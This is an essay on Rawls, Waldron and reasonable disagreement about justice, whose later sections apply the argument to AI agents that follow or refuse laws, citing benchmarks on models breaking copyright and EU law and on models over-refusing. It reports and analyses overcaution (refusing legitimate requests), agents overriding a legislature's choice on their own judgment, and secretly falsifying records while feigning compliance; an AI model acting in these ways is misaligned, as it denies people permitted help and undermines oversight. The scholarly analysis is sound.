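Citizens who side with Tomasi disagree with those who side with Edmundson about what the first principle protects, but both groups accept some version of it. Many voters accept neither of Rawls's principles. Some think people deserve whatever they can earn in a free market, and others think a tax is just if it makes the country richer. A legislature can't stay within the range of just laws until someone settles whose principles determine that range.

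### Waldron on justice as a disputed question

Jeremy Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999) is about this problem. Waldron began from Rawls's own explanation, in *Political Liberalism*, of why honest and careful people disagree about religion and the good life. Rawls called the causes "the burdens of judgment". Riker (2007), in *Law and Legitimacy*, lists six of them: evidence is complex, people who agree on what matters weigh it differently, important concepts have borderline cases, people's different life experiences shape their judgments, there are often good reasons on both sides of a question, and no set of institutions can accommodate every value.

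Waldron objects that people disagree about justice for the same reasons. A cleaner who has lived on benefits and a shopkeeper who has paid for them may disagree about how much the state should guarantee, without either being selfish or stupid. Waldron wrote that disagreement on matters of principle is "not the exception but the rule in politics".

His argument is compatible with there being a truth about justice. Even if the difference principle is correct, nobody can show that it is in a way that ends the disagreement, so a legislator who appeals to it is offering one more opinion for others to accept or reject.

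The school bills from earlier show what this does to the permitted range. Suppose a nurse accepts both of Rawls's principles. A farmer accepts the basic liberties and fair opportunity, but thinks that beyond those, justice requires only a guaranteed minimum income. A shopkeeper thinks that nobody should pay a higher rate of tax because he earns more, and that students should pay for their own degrees. They might judge the five bills as follows:

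| Bill | Nurse | Farmer | Shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales tax with a rebate | Just | Just | Just |
| Progressive income tax | Just | Just | Unjust |
| Flat charge | Unjust | Just, if everyone stays above the minimum | Just |
| High university fees | Unjust | Unjust | Just |
| Tax on one church | Unjust | Unjust | Unjust |

Each of them counts a different range of laws as just. If the nurse tells the others that the flat charge lies outside the range, as though there were only one, she is asking them to defer to her theory of justice.

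Disagreement about the principles does not arise in *A Theory of Justice* because the book describes what Rawls called a well-ordered society, in which everyone accepts the same principles and knows that everyone else does. His ideal legislators disagree about evidence and weights, but never about whether to apply the difference principle. Waldron thought a theory of politics should start from the disagreements actual legislators have. He concluded that citizens owe respect to the decisions of a large, representative assembly that debates and then votes, and that a court should not overrule the assembly on the basis of rights whose content people dispute.

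### The regress

Suppose parliament passes the flat charge. The nurse says it is outside the permitted range and wants a constitutional court to decide. The shopkeeper thinks judges should not rule on taxes and wants a referendum. They need another procedure to choose between a court and a referendum, and they may disagree about that procedure too.

The nurse and the shopkeeper might agree to use whichever procedure produces just laws most often. But they disagree about which laws are just, so the nurse will count the flat charge as a failure and the shopkeeper will count it as a success. They might instead look for the fairest procedure, but they are arguing about precisely that, whether it is fairer for judges or voters to decide. Waluchow (2005), who defends judicial review in *Constitutions as Living Trees*, quotes Waldron's summary of the difficulty, that constitutional choice looks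 like "disagreement all the way down".

The regress concerns who may decide, so Rawls could say that it does not affect what is just. If his principles are correct, the flat charge is unjust even if a court upholds it or voters approve it in a referendum. But he cannot set the regress aside completely, because on his view the sales tax is just only once a legislature authorised by a just constitution has enacted it. Citizens who dispute the constitution can therefore dispute whether the legislature's vote made a law just, even one they all think is within the range.

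In practice, people usually keep using the procedure they already have. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that old constitutions are "valid just because they are there", provided that they stay within the limits of morality. He added that this holds only if morality leaves open some questions about the form of government and the content of rights. Waluchow agrees, and gives the example that some Canadians think their Charter of Rights and Freedoms should have included a right to property, but few of them think the Charter is illegitimate without one.

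Raz's argument about constitutions resembles Rawls's account of legislation. Raz argues that several constitutions are acceptable, and that the one a country has adopted binds its citizens because they have adopted it. People can still disagree about where the moral limits on constitutions lie. But they can use their constitution to make laws without agreeing that it is the best one, or even on how to choose the best one.

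### Experiments with a partial veil of ignorance

Perhaps people disagree about justice mainly because they know what they stand to gain. If so, the disagreement should shrink when they don't know. The social scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested this by putting small groups of students behind something like a veil of ignorance. They taught the students four principles for distributing income:

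- Make the lowest income as high as possible, which was their version of the difference principle.
- Make the average income as high as possible.
- Make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or floor.
- Make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

Each group discussed the principles and tried to agree unanimously on one. The experimenters then randomly assigned each student to an income class and paid them according to the principle the group had chosen. The students therefore had to choose before they knew whether they would be rich or poor.

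Most groups chose the highest average income with a guaranteed floor, and very few chose the difference principle. The groups that wanted a floor set it at different levels. When researchers repeated the experiment elsewhere, including in Poland, groups again preferred a floor.

These results do not refute Rawls, because he was not predicting what students would do. His parties choose the terms of their whole lives without knowing their own attitude to risk, whereas the students knew theirs and risked only a little money. The students also chose only a distribution of income, not the liberties and opportunities that Rawls's principles protect first. Even if they had all chosen the difference principle, this would not have shown that it was just, because a unanimous choice can be mistaken.

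The experiments bear more directly on Waldron's claim and give it mixed support. Students who did not know their own positions still rejected the difference principle, so self-interest cannot be the only reason people reject it. But the groups agreed on a principle, which Waldron's account of politics might not lead us to expect. That principle resembles restricted utility, the view Rawls found hardest to argue against. Under such a principle, the height of the floor matters a great deal, as it did in the choice between Economies C and D.

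### Whether majority rule survives the argument

Waldron thought that majority rule respects everyone because it gives each person's view equal weight. But majority rule is itself a controversial way to make decisions. Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, argued that Waldron seems to hold three claims that cannot all be true:

- *No Reasonable Objection*: political power is illegitimate unless it has a basis beyond reasonable objection.
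- *Deep Disagreement*: every position on what fairness, justice or legitimacy requires is open to reasonable disagreement.
- *Fair Proceduralism*: a political decision can have authority because a majority made it, after debate, by a process that was fair to everyone.

Fair Proceduralism is a position on what legitimacy requires. If Deep Disagreement is true, someone can reasonably reject Fair Proceduralism, and No Reasonable Objection then implies that it cannot justify anyone's power. The same reasoning applies to every other basis for government, so the two claims together imply anarchism.

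Estlund thinks Waldron should give up Deep Disagreement and accept that some objections cannot defeat a claim to authority, even though the people who make them are neither crazy nor vicious. Estlund admits that this is unseemly, but he sees no other way to keep both legitimate government and the idea that it must be justifiable to each citizen. If Estlund is right, Waldron loses his main advantage over Rawls. If Waldron may set aside some sincere objections to majority rule, he cannot criticize Rawls merely for setting aside some sincere objections to freedom of conscience.

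Waldron replied to an earlier version of Estlund's comments by suggesting that perhaps a citizen has a duty to obey laws only if the state can justify them to him, but the state is permitted to enforce them even if it can't. Estlund answered that the state could then have enforced the best laws from the start, over everyone's reasonable objections, without needing a vote.

Waldron also asked why a fair procedure should be a vote, since a coin toss between two bills treats every citizen alike. He acknowledged that nobody would want to make laws that way, and argued that majority rule is better because it gives each person the greatest equal chance of deciding the result. He was comparing majority rule with a lottery in which an official draws one voter's ballot and enacts whatever is on it.

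His mathematics is sound. With *n* voters, the lottery gives each a chance of 1/*n*. Under majority rule, a voter decides the result when all the others are tied. If *n* is odd and each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of this is

C(*n* − 1, (*n* − 1)/2) / 2ⁿ⁻¹,

where C counts the ways to choose voters, as before. For three voters this is 50 per cent, against 33 per cent in the lottery. For 101 voters it is about 8 per cent, against 1 per cent.

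But Estlund doubts that fairness requires people to have this chance of deciding. A coin toss is fair even though it gives nobody any chance of deciding. If a high chance of deciding mattered so much, a parliament of three would be better than one of 101. Waldron wanted large, varied assemblies that argue before they vote, and Estlund thinks the obvious reason to want them is that they are more likely to decide well.

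Comparing majority rule with a coin toss is also a useful test of Rawls's account. Three of the five school bills are unjust by his principles, so a random draw would pick an unjust one 60 per cent of the time, and a legislature ought to do better. But neither the sales tax nor the income tax is unjust, so tossing a coin between them would do no injustice. Rawls would need some other reason to prefer a vote there, such as the effect of equal political rights on citizens' self-respect. His stronger reason for majority rule therefore depends on its tendency to keep laws within the range of just laws, and it can have that tendency only if there is a fact about which laws are in the range.

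Waldron doubted that people who disagree about justice could ever agree that a procedure tends to achieve it. Estlund answers that they need not agree on a theory of justice first. Scientists defend their methods without already knowing the results, by arguing that the methods tend to find the truth whatever it is. Someone might defend parliamentary debate in the same way. If farmers tell parliament that a levy would bankrupt most small farms, the information helps both the nurse and the shopkeeper apply their own principles. Estlund concedes that nobody has yet shown beyond reasonable dispute that democracy tends to achieve justice. It seems easier to argue that debate corrects mistakes about facts, such as the effect of a levy, than mistakes about principles, since it is less clear how debate would show the shopkeeper that he was wrong about what people deserve.

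Enoch (2006), in *Taking disagreement seriously*, raised other difficulties for Waldron's general political philosophy. One concerns the demand that a procedure settle disagreements. A government needs procedures that produce a decision it can act on, but Waldron sometimes seems to want a decision that everyone accepts as legitimate, which Enoch considers impossibly demanding. If Enoch is right, the regress is less alarming, because a court or parliament can settle what the government will do this year while citizens still dispute its authority.

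Enoch also denies that a majority's decision has to exclude every other consideration. Parliament's vote for the flat charge may be a strong reason to collect it, but a great enough injustice could outweigh that reason. Similarly, Rawls holds that citizens must comply with mildly unjust laws but not with gravely unjust ones.

Waldron's best answer to the regress may be that a country should use the procedure it already has, even to decide whether to change that procedure. Enoch objects that this replaces Waldron's original argument with a practical one. Waldron had defended majority rule because it respects people's right to take part, but the new argument supports it only where majorities already rule. In a country where judges have had final authority for two centuries, the same reasoning would seem to support the judges.

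### Rawls's family of liberal conceptions

Riker argues that Rawls had conceded much of Waldron's point by about 1980, long before *Law and Disagreement*. In his later work, Rawls expected all reasonable citizens to accept some member of a family of liberal conceptions of justice, but no longer expected them all to accept justice as fairness. Each conception in the family guarantees certain basic rights, liberties and opportunities, gives these priority over the general good and over ideals of human excellence, and ensures that all citizens have adequate means to use their freedoms. Rawls developed the idea in his 1997 essay *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, reprinted in the 2005 edition of *Political Liberalism*.

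The nurse and the farmer belong to this family, and so does the shopkeeper, as long as he accepts that the state should guarantee everyone adequate means. A libertarian who rejects any such guarantee does not belong, and neither does someone who wants the state to enforce the true religion.

Rawls also shifted his attention from justice to legitimacy. *Disagreement, Concepts and Convergence* (Sudarshan 2020) describes this as the natural move for a theory that takes disagreement about justice seriously. Citizens who cannot agree on what is just can still ask which enforceable rules they all have enough moral reason to coordinate on. Legitimacy is a weaker standard than justice, because Rawls's principle of legitimacy requires only that citizens could reasonably endorse the constitutional essentials. The nurse can think the flat charge unjust and still accept that parliament had the right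 to pass it.

Rawls therefore has a range of just laws and a wider range of legitimate ones. His two principles still determine which laws are just, and he always thought justice as fairness the most reasonable member of the family. But citizens can recognise the range of legitimate laws without accepting the difference principle. In the school example, the sales tax, the income tax and the flat charge might all be legitimate. Waldron's argument doesn't undermine this wider range unless people also disagree about the constitutional essentials.

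The philosopher Gerald Gaus argues that reasonable citizens can disagree about the principles of justice themselves. In *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, he imagines a citizen called Alpha, who thinks that a just constitution must protect private property, provide a minimum income and let people keep what they deserve. A majority that accepts justice as fairness adopts a constitution that permits socialism, and the legislature then creates a socialist market economy. Alpha's view is popular and seems as reasonable as the majority's. If Alpha cannot reasonably be expected to endorse this constitution, the government's power over him is illegitimate by Rawls's own standard.

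Rawls accepted that citizens could vote on a constitutional question like any other, and that public reason seldom leads to close agreement. Gaus thinks Rawls could say this only by lowering the standard for a legitimate constitution, from one that everyone can be expected to endorse to one that everyone can see as reasonable. Rawls's own constitution fails the stricter standard. But the lower standard would also admit a constitution based on John Stuart Mill's liberalism, with its ideal of individuality, since many people who reject Mill's view can see that it is reasonable. Rawls wanted to exclude such constitutions because they depend on a particular view of the good life.

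Rawls would reply that Mill's ideal concerns how to live, while Alpha and the majority disagree about political values. Gaus answers that people also disagree about what counts as political. This seems right, and it weakens Rawls's contrast between the two kinds of constitution. The example of Alpha is less damaging. A constitution that permits socialism does not require it, and Alpha can campaign for private ownership at every election. A constitution that entrenched private property would deny people who agree with Edmundson the same chance. Leaving the question to the legislature gives neither side what it thinks justice requires, but the losing side can try again at later elections.

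Some critics doubt that Rawls's theory can help legislators who have not already accepted it. *Rawls and Political Realism* reports that *political realists*, who think philosophers should start from the conditions of actual politics, call his views "damagingly indeterminate". They complain that he leaves open how to apply his principles and gives no guidance for the political judgment this takes. The complaint about guidance goes too far, since his four-stage sequence sets out what legislators should consider and ignore. But legislators who do not accept his theory cannot use this guidance.

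Andrew Mason gives Rawls a qualified defence in *Rawlsian Theory and the Circumstances of Politics* (2010). He asks whether people who disagree widely about justice, and are unlikely to stop, can use Rawls's theory to decide how to proceed. He concludes that such disagreement does not make ideal theory redundant. But he thinks people also need a nonideal theory that does more than work out how to apply ideal principles in difficult conditions. It would have to be partly independent of ideal theory, with a notion of legitimacy rather different from the one central to Rawls's. On this view, the nurse can still use the difference principle to decide which laws to vote for, but she needs another theory to decide how to treat the people who outvote her.

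### Who counts as reasonable

Whether Rawls has answered Waldron depends on what "reasonable" means. Riker points out that Rawls seems to have used "reasonable disagreement" in two ways. Sometimes it covers any disagreement that comes from the burdens of judgment. At other times it covers only disagreements between people whose views are compatible with the essentials of liberal democracy.

Suppose a devout man has thought about politics as honestly and carefully as anyone and concluded that the state should pay the clergy of the true church and no others. His disagreement with Rawls is reasonable in the wider sense, so a constitution that treats all churches equally is open to reasonable objection. In the narrower sense, his disagreement is unreasonable and does not count against the constitution, but then the constitution passes Rawls's test partly because Rawls has left out the people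 who would object to it.

Rawls has therefore turned much of the dispute into one about what is "reasonable". If citizens disagree about whether the devout man's objection is reasonable, they need some way to decide, and the regress can begin again if they disagree about that too.

However, Waldron has the same problem. He accepts that only good-faith disagreement matters, so somebody has to say which disagreements are in good faith. Estlund gives the example of a citizen who rejects every proposal that would not make him king. No theory of legitimacy can give that man a veto, so every such theory needs a line between objections that count and those that do not. Rawls's line excludes more people than Waldron's, and he owes them a better explanation than he gave. Still, it is an improvement to argue about this, because the nurse no longer needs everyone to accept the difference principle,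 only that a government should protect certain liberties and leave nobody without the means to use them.

Sudarshan would ask for less agreement still. He argues that political liberalism cannot achieve a stable order among people who disagree about justice, because it requires them all to endorse the same rules. He proposes that they need only accept a rule in their circumstances, for their own moral reasons, while they keep campaigning for the rules they think best. He calls this "ordered moral warfare". It describes the outvoted nurse quite well, since she pays the flat charge and works to repeal it. But she must still have a moral reason to accept the charge, and Sudarshan restricts his theory to reasonable people, so he too has to decide who counts as reasonable.

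### Gaus's test

Gaus proposed to do without a single theory of justice. His view, justificatory liberalism, requires the state to justify coercion to citizens by reasons they can share or accept. In later work he developed this into a test for particular rules. A rule is eligible if every reasonable person, judging by her own values, would rather have it than have no rule on the matter.

Suppose the three citizens rank the school bills, along with the option of passing no law and leaving the schools short of money:

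| Rank | Nurse | Farmer | Shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income tax | Sales tax | Flat charge |
| 2 | Sales tax | Income tax | Sales tax |
| 3 | Flat charge | Flat charge | University fees |
| 4 | *No law* | *No law* | *No law* |
| 5 | University fees | University fees | Income tax |
| 6 | Church tax | Church tax | Church tax |

All three citizens prefer the sales tax and the flat charge to having no law, so both bills are eligible. They don't all prefer the same one, so they need another way to choose, such as a vote. As in Rawls's theory, the result is a range of permissible laws, but the range is different. It includes the flat charge, which the nurse thinks unjust but would accept for the sake of the schools, and excludes the progressive income tax, which Rawls's principles permit, because the shopkeeper would rather have no law than that tax.

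This test is attractive because nobody has to accept anyone else's principles, but it gives the most power to people who would manage best without a law. If the shopkeeper sent his children to a private school, he might rank "no law" second, and then only the flat charge would be eligible. If a fourth citizen preferred no law to every bill, no bill would be eligible and the schools would get nothing. Gaus accepted that his approach tends to favour limited government.

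Rawls's original position also gives some people a veto, but to different people. His parties start from equal shares, so those who gain least from an inequality can refuse it, whereas Gaus's citizens start from having no rule, so those who gain least from a law can refuse the law. Choosing between these starting points requires deciding whether equal shares or the absence of coercion needs less justification, and people have long disagreed about that.

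### Disputed edges and an agreed core

There can still be a permitted range despite these disagreements. The nurse, the farmer and the shopkeeper disagree about the income tax, the flat charge and the fees, but they all think the sales tax just and the church tax unjust. They can therefore agree, without settling their other disputes, that a parliament would act justly by enacting the sales tax and unjustly by enacting the church tax.

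The political philosopher Laura Valentini makes a similar distinction about constitutional rights. She writes that people disagree somewhat about which rights belong in a constitution, but that we can plausibly assume a society must protect some core rights if it is to treat its members as equals. Waldron relies on a similar assumption in a later essay against judicial review (2006), which assumes a society whose members are committed to individual rights and disagree about what those rights require. He also says that people on both sides need to share a theory of why the procedure that settles their disagreements is legitimate. His argument is strongest for disputes about the details of rights, where he thinks a parliament should have the last word, and it is much weaker where a majority wants to take away a minority's vote.

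An agreed core may consist only of prohibitions. A parliament divided among the four views of economic systems compared earlier could not find a system that everyone thought just, but it would know that it must not adopt command socialism.

Even what the principles prohibit depends on whose views count. Suppose a fourth citizen thinks the taxed church is heretical and supports the tax. Then there is no bill that every citizen rejects. Rawls would say that this citizen's view is unreasonable, and this judgment is easy to defend because the man would not accept the same tax on his own church. The shopkeeper's view is harder to dismiss, because he is willing to pay the flat charge himself.

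## What the argument implies for AI systems that follow legislatures

An outvoted citizen can pay a tax she thinks unjust and campaign to repeal it. Companies now sell AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. An agent that files tax returns or manages staff will also encounter disputed laws, and its developer has to decide how it should respond to them. If a legislature's vote can make one of several permissible laws just, that seems to be a reason to build agents that follow legislatures. Rawls did not write about AI, so any such conclusion is an inference from what he said about citizens and parliaments.

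### Proposals to make AI systems follow the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in high-stakes settings should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. Their main example is government. A president who wants to spy illegally on his opponents needs help from officials, some of whom may refuse. An "AI henchman", their term for an agent built only to be loyal, would not refuse, and immunity rules often shield governments from lawsuits afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, including those in the core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Earlier writers imagined programmers translating a few statutes into code, but current AI systems can read the statutes themselves.

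The idea of law-following AI is still new. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars and does not claim that they reached a consensus.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways developers can use law to guide AI systems. They can train a system to comply with legal rules, teach it lawyers' methods of interpretation so that it handles a vague instruction such as "respect privacy" more predictably, and borrow legal structures such as the duties an employee owes an employer. Only the first bears directly on Rawls's argument. Under it, an agent building a website should respect copyright as a human designer must, whether or not copyright law applies to AI systems.

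The main reason Kolt and colleagues give is legitimacy. People may never agree whether an action is right, but they often have a formal process for deciding whether it is lawful. In a democracy they can write to legislators, comment on proposed regulations and serve on juries. They have much less say over the rules AI companies write for their models.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, separates legitimacy from good performance. Even if an AI system behaved well, people could still ask what right a company had to set its rules. Abiri thinks careful procedures can make private rules less arbitrary but cannot give them the authority of a political community. He defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that somebody holds power rightfully. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, warn against relying on such beliefs, since the public thought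 well of Enron before its misconduct came out. They ask whether the power is in fact morally permissible, which is closer to Rawls's question.

The legitimacy argument is a good argument about who should decide, but it supports obeying a law more than it supports believing the law is just. Kolt and colleagues accept that legal compliance is only a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI.

Developers' rules for their models already mention law. According to Kolt and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, requires them to comply with applicable laws and ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Anthropic's original constitution for its model Claude, from 2023, included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on Apple's terms of service. The 2026 version dropped these texts and tries to give more guidance on what to do when values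 conflict. A rule to comply with applicable law does not settle what a model should do when citizens dispute whether the law is just. And if a model follows parliament only because a company document requires it to, the company can change that requirement without asking parliament.

### Tests of whether models obey the law

In practice, models often break the law without anyone asking them to. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) had 11 models choose from 200 photographs for a commercial web page, for merchandise such as T-shirts, and for a presentation to investors. Half the photographs came from the US National Park Service and were free to use, and half came from a commercial library and were copyrighted. The researchers matched the two halves for subject and quality, so that a model could reliably tell them apart only by reading the copyright notice in each file's data.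 They varied the wording of the request and ran each combination of task and wording 240 times. They also gave equivalent tasks to 176 people.

These are the percentages of web-page trials that ended with a copyrighted picture:

| | No mention of copyright | Told to respect copyright | Told to hurry | Told not to worry about licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38.3 | 10.8 | 40.0 | 19.6 |
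| GPT-5.2 | 40.4 | 12.9 | 42.5 | 25.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 49.6 | 24.2 | 53.3 | 64.6 |
| People | 35.7 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 46.7 |

When the request did not mention copyright, Llama-4-Scout did no better than chance, since picking a picture at random would break the law half the time. The researchers also read the records of 100 violations by three of the models. In about 45 per cent of them, the model never opened the copyright notice. In about 10 per cent, it recognised the risk but put the user's wishes first. Most of these violations therefore look more like carelessness than defiance.

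In the last column, every proprietary model (one whose developer keeps it private) broke the law less often when the user dismissed copyright than when the user did not mention it, while models that anyone can download broke it more often. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright may prompt the proprietary models to comply.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on European law, in areas such as data protection, discrimination and consumer rights. The researchers wrote 60 ordinary requests that an agent could carry out legally or illegally, expanded them to 600 by generating variants, and ran each one ten times. The share of legal actions ranged from 38.1 per cent for Qwen3 14B to 55.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Giving Gemini the text of the relevant laws, with instructions to comply, made little difference. These figures are rough,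 because the variants were of lower quality than the original requests and the researchers discarded trials in which a model did not use the necessary tool, about 70 per cent of trials in the worst-affected category. The models in both tests date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports a third test, which looked for the opposite fault. It used 1,290 invented cases, and in most of them a user wanted help getting round a rule. The rule came from a body with no right to make it, was indefensible, was unfairly applied, or was sound but the user had a good reason to break it. The researchers tried to keep only cases in which a reasonable person would see the injustice immediately. Across 18 model configurations, the models refused 75.4 per cent of these requests. They engaged with the reason against the rule in 57.5 per cent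 of cases, but often refused anyway.

Many of these rules came from landlords, employers and clubs, and it was the user who wanted to disobey them. The test therefore cannot show whether a model would itself enforce an unjust statute, but it suggests that models often treat a rule as binding even when they can state what is wrong with it.

### Rawls's two conditions and a machine

Kolt and colleagues cite Rawls but do not use his idea of a permitted range of laws. Under his account of quasi-pure procedural justice, a law is just if it falls within that range and a legislature authorised by a just constitution enacted it.

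An agent can usually find out whether a legislature has enacted a law, whether the law is still in force and whether courts have ruled against it. But it cannot look up whether the constitution is just, or whether the law falls within the range that Rawls's principles allow.

To check those things, a model would need a theory of justice. A model given Rawls's two principles would reject the flat school charge, as the nurse did, while one given the farmer's principle of a guaranteed minimum would accept the charge as long as everyone stayed above that minimum. Either way, the company that developed the model would have settled a question that citizens still dispute, which legal alignment is supposed to prevent.

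Rawls thought that citizens of a nearly just society should comply even with many laws outside the range of just ones, as long as the injustice is not too great. An agent that did the same could decide whether to comply without finding the edge of the range. It would only have to recognise laws too unjust to bind anyone. This still takes judgment, but people who disagree about taxes can agree much more about which laws are that unjust.

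Rawls's claim that his principles permit a range of just laws provides only part of the case for AI systems to follow the law. It explains why an agent should not treat a law as unjust merely because another law would also have been just. Most of the case for compliance rests on his separate argument that people should support a nearly just constitution even when it produces some bad laws.

### Three policies

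A developer could tell its agents to

1. follow any valid law,
2. follow the law unless the system itself judges it unjust, or
3. follow the law except where it plainly violates a basic liberty.

In each case, an AI system that does not follow a law should openly decline to help. Pretending to comply while secretly altering the records is much more dangerous, because nobody can correct a mistake they do not know about.

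Invented figures show how the policies differ. Of 1,000 laws, 10 plainly violate a basic liberty, 40 are unjust in milder ways, and 950 are just. An agent that judges every law for itself recognises 9 of the 10 plain violations and judges 90% of the other laws correctly. An agent that looks only for plain violations also recognises 9 of the 10, and mistakes 2 of the 950 just laws for plain violations.

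| Policy | Plain violations obeyed | Milder injustices obeyed | Just laws refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow any valid law | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Follow the law unless the system judges it unjust | 1 | 4 | 95 |
| Follow the law except for plain violations | 1 | 40 | 2 |

Under the second policy, an AI system obeys 36 fewer mildly unjust laws than under the third, but refuses 93 more just ones. On these figures, the second policy is better only if obeying a mildly unjust law is more than two and a half times as bad as refusing a just one. Rawls would be unlikely to accept that, since he thought citizens have a duty to obey mildly unjust laws.

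A more accurate system would make the second policy look better. One that judged 99 laws in 100 correctly would refuse only about 10 just laws. But it is hard to see how the public could confirm such a figure while people disagree about which laws are just. Accuracy also has no meaning in some cases. If both the benefit with inspections and the smaller benefit without them are within the range of just laws, an agent that refuses to administer one of them has replaced parliament's choice with its own, however carefully it reasoned.

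Kolt and colleagues raise a similar worry, that an AI system which picks the laws it will follow could weaken the equal application of law and, in time, the rule of law. But they also say that a well-aligned system clearly would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, and that systems which never resisted any law might create even harder problems. They leave open what a system should do about a tax that exploits most of the population, or one that harms a minority too weak to change it.

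The third policy seems closest to their position, although they do not propose it in these words. An agent following it would apply both taxes and refuse only a tax that plainly attacked a basic liberty, such as a tax on one church. Rawls gave similar advice about civil disobedience, because violations of the difference principle are hard to prove.

However, the third policy is too narrow. A law that cut off food to a starving province might not violate any liberty on Rawls's list. Rawls later counted a social minimum among the constitutional essentials, so a developer who follows him should also have its agents refuse to obey laws that plainly deny people basic needs.

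Somebody must also decide which violations count as plain. One test is whether people with different views of justice would agree, as the nurse, the farmer and the shopkeeper agreed about the church tax. A developer could publish its list of plain violations in advance, with reasons. Abiri argues that people need to see the rules that govern them, understand the reasons for them and have a real chance to contest them before an impartial reviewer. People could contest a published list more easily than a general instruction to avoid injustice, but a company would still have written it.

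### A ban on firing by AI alone

In 2026, California considered a ban on firing workers solely on the basis of an AI system's decision. Suppose such a ban is in force there but not in a neighbouring state.

Both arrangements could be within the range. A human manager may catch mistakes, and being fired by a machine may damage a worker's self-respect. But the review costs money, which might lead firms to hire fewer unskilled workers. Economists could disagree about how many fewer, and legislators could disagree about how much self-respect matters compared with income. Neither state plainly violates a basic liberty.

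In the California case, an agent should follow the ban under both the first and third policies. Under the second, an agent might ignore the ban after concluding that it harms poor workers more than it helps them. This would be a clear mistake on Rawls's account, because reasonable legislators could favour the ban.

Following a law that requires human approval for dismissals may take some care. If an AI system sends a manager 200 dismissals to approve in an hour, he has 18 seconds for each, and the system is still effectively making the decisions. Kolt and colleagues want AI systems to follow the purpose of a law as well as its wording. Here that would mean giving the manager the evidence on both sides and enough time to read it.

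The neighbouring state is a harder case because its law permits firing by AI but does not require it. An agent that declined would break no law, so none of the three policies settles what it should do. The legislature may have debated a ban and voted it down, or it may never have considered the subject. Rawls held that a vote can help make a law just, but he did not say the same about cases where the legislature never voted.

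Stone and Mittelstadt assume that companies need no further justification for powers that a legitimate government has given them, such as the power to hire and fire. But if automation changes that power, or gives outside technical experts a share of it, they think the new relationship needs its own justification. On this view, even if an employer has the right to fire a driver, a software company needs a separate justification for deciding how employers fire people.

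Any choice the developer makes will affect people who had no say in it. If most employers in both states use one model, and it refuses to fire anyone without human review, the developer has in effect extended California's law to the neighbouring state. This caution may protect a worker there, but it intrudes on a decision that belongs to that state's voters. If the permitted range allows different laws in different places, the developer should probably let employers decide where the law is silent, and let its agents point out the risks. This is an inference from Rawls, and someone who thinks every worker has a right to a human decision would reject it.

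The agent must also know which state's law applies. A worker may live in California while her employer is in a neighbouring state and the model runs on servers in a third. Kolt and colleagues list these locations as possible answers and note that people disagree about who should choose among them. An agent that is unsure could ask a lawyer before it sends the dismissal. It should not choose a state because its law is the most convenient.

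### A law that takes away the vote

Suppose a parliament passes a law that bars an ethnic minority from voting, and the election office tells its AI agent to delete 40,000 names from the electoral roll.

In many countries the constitution forbids such a law. The law is then invalid, so the agent should refuse even under the first policy. This is one reason it matters that O'Keefe and colleagues include constitutional law among an agent's duties. If the constitution permits the law or the courts have upheld it, the agent deletes the names under the first policy, refuses under the second if it judges correctly, and refuses under the third.

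Refusal seems right, and not only because the wrong is serious. People who lose a vote on taxes can try again at the next election, but this law prevents these 40,000 people from doing so. Rawls defended compliance with unjust laws partly as something people must accept to have a process in which everyone has an equal vote, and this law removes the minority from that process. A mistaken refusal is also easier to undo than mistaken compliance. Officials can still delete the names by hand or ask a court to rule if the agent wrongly refuses, but if it wrongly complies, the new parliament may have its majority because of the deletion.

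Some attacks on the vote are harder to see. In *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898), the US Supreme Court upheld voting rules that included a literacy test. The rules did not mention race, but officials used them to keep Black citizens from voting. An agent that read only the text would find no plain violation, but one that processed the applications might notice that officials failed nearly all the Black applicants, including teachers. The third policy works here only if "plainly" covers a law's effects as well as its wording.

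A modern law that requires voters to show a passport would be harder to judge. It might exclude many poor citizens, or very few if the state issued passports for free. People who care about equal political liberty disagree about such laws, so an agent following the third policy should normally apply this one and report how many people it turns away.

### Where the comparison with a citizen fails

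Rawls's argument for complying with unjust laws is about citizens, who benefit from majority rule and share in it, whereas an AI system has no vote. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) describes the proposal of O'Keefe and colleagues as "legal actorship" without legal personhood, which would give AI agents legal duties without the full rights of persons.

The lack of a vote may not matter much by itself. A foreign student has no vote either, and she is still expected to obey the tax laws. But those laws are part of a system that protects her interests, and it is uncertain whether an AI system has any. The duty of the people it works for is a firmer basis for its compliance. An accountant may not hide money for a client who has a duty to pay tax, and the same reasoning applies to an AI system that does the accounts, whether or not the system itself can have obligations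 to a constitution.

Rawls's account of civil disobedience applies less well to AI systems. In his account, protesters show their sincerity by accepting the legal penalty, but a court cannot imprison a model. An AI agent's refusal is closer to conscientious refusal, such as a soldier's refusal to shoot prisoners.

Scale makes a larger difference. A benefits system might have 10,000 offices, each with a clerk who has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a just benefit rule is too unjust to apply. If the clerks judge independently, about 1,000 offices will stop applying the rule. If every office instead uses the same model, and that model has a 10 per cent chance of making the same mistake, the average number of refusals is the same, but there is a 10 per cent chance that every office stops applying the rule at once.

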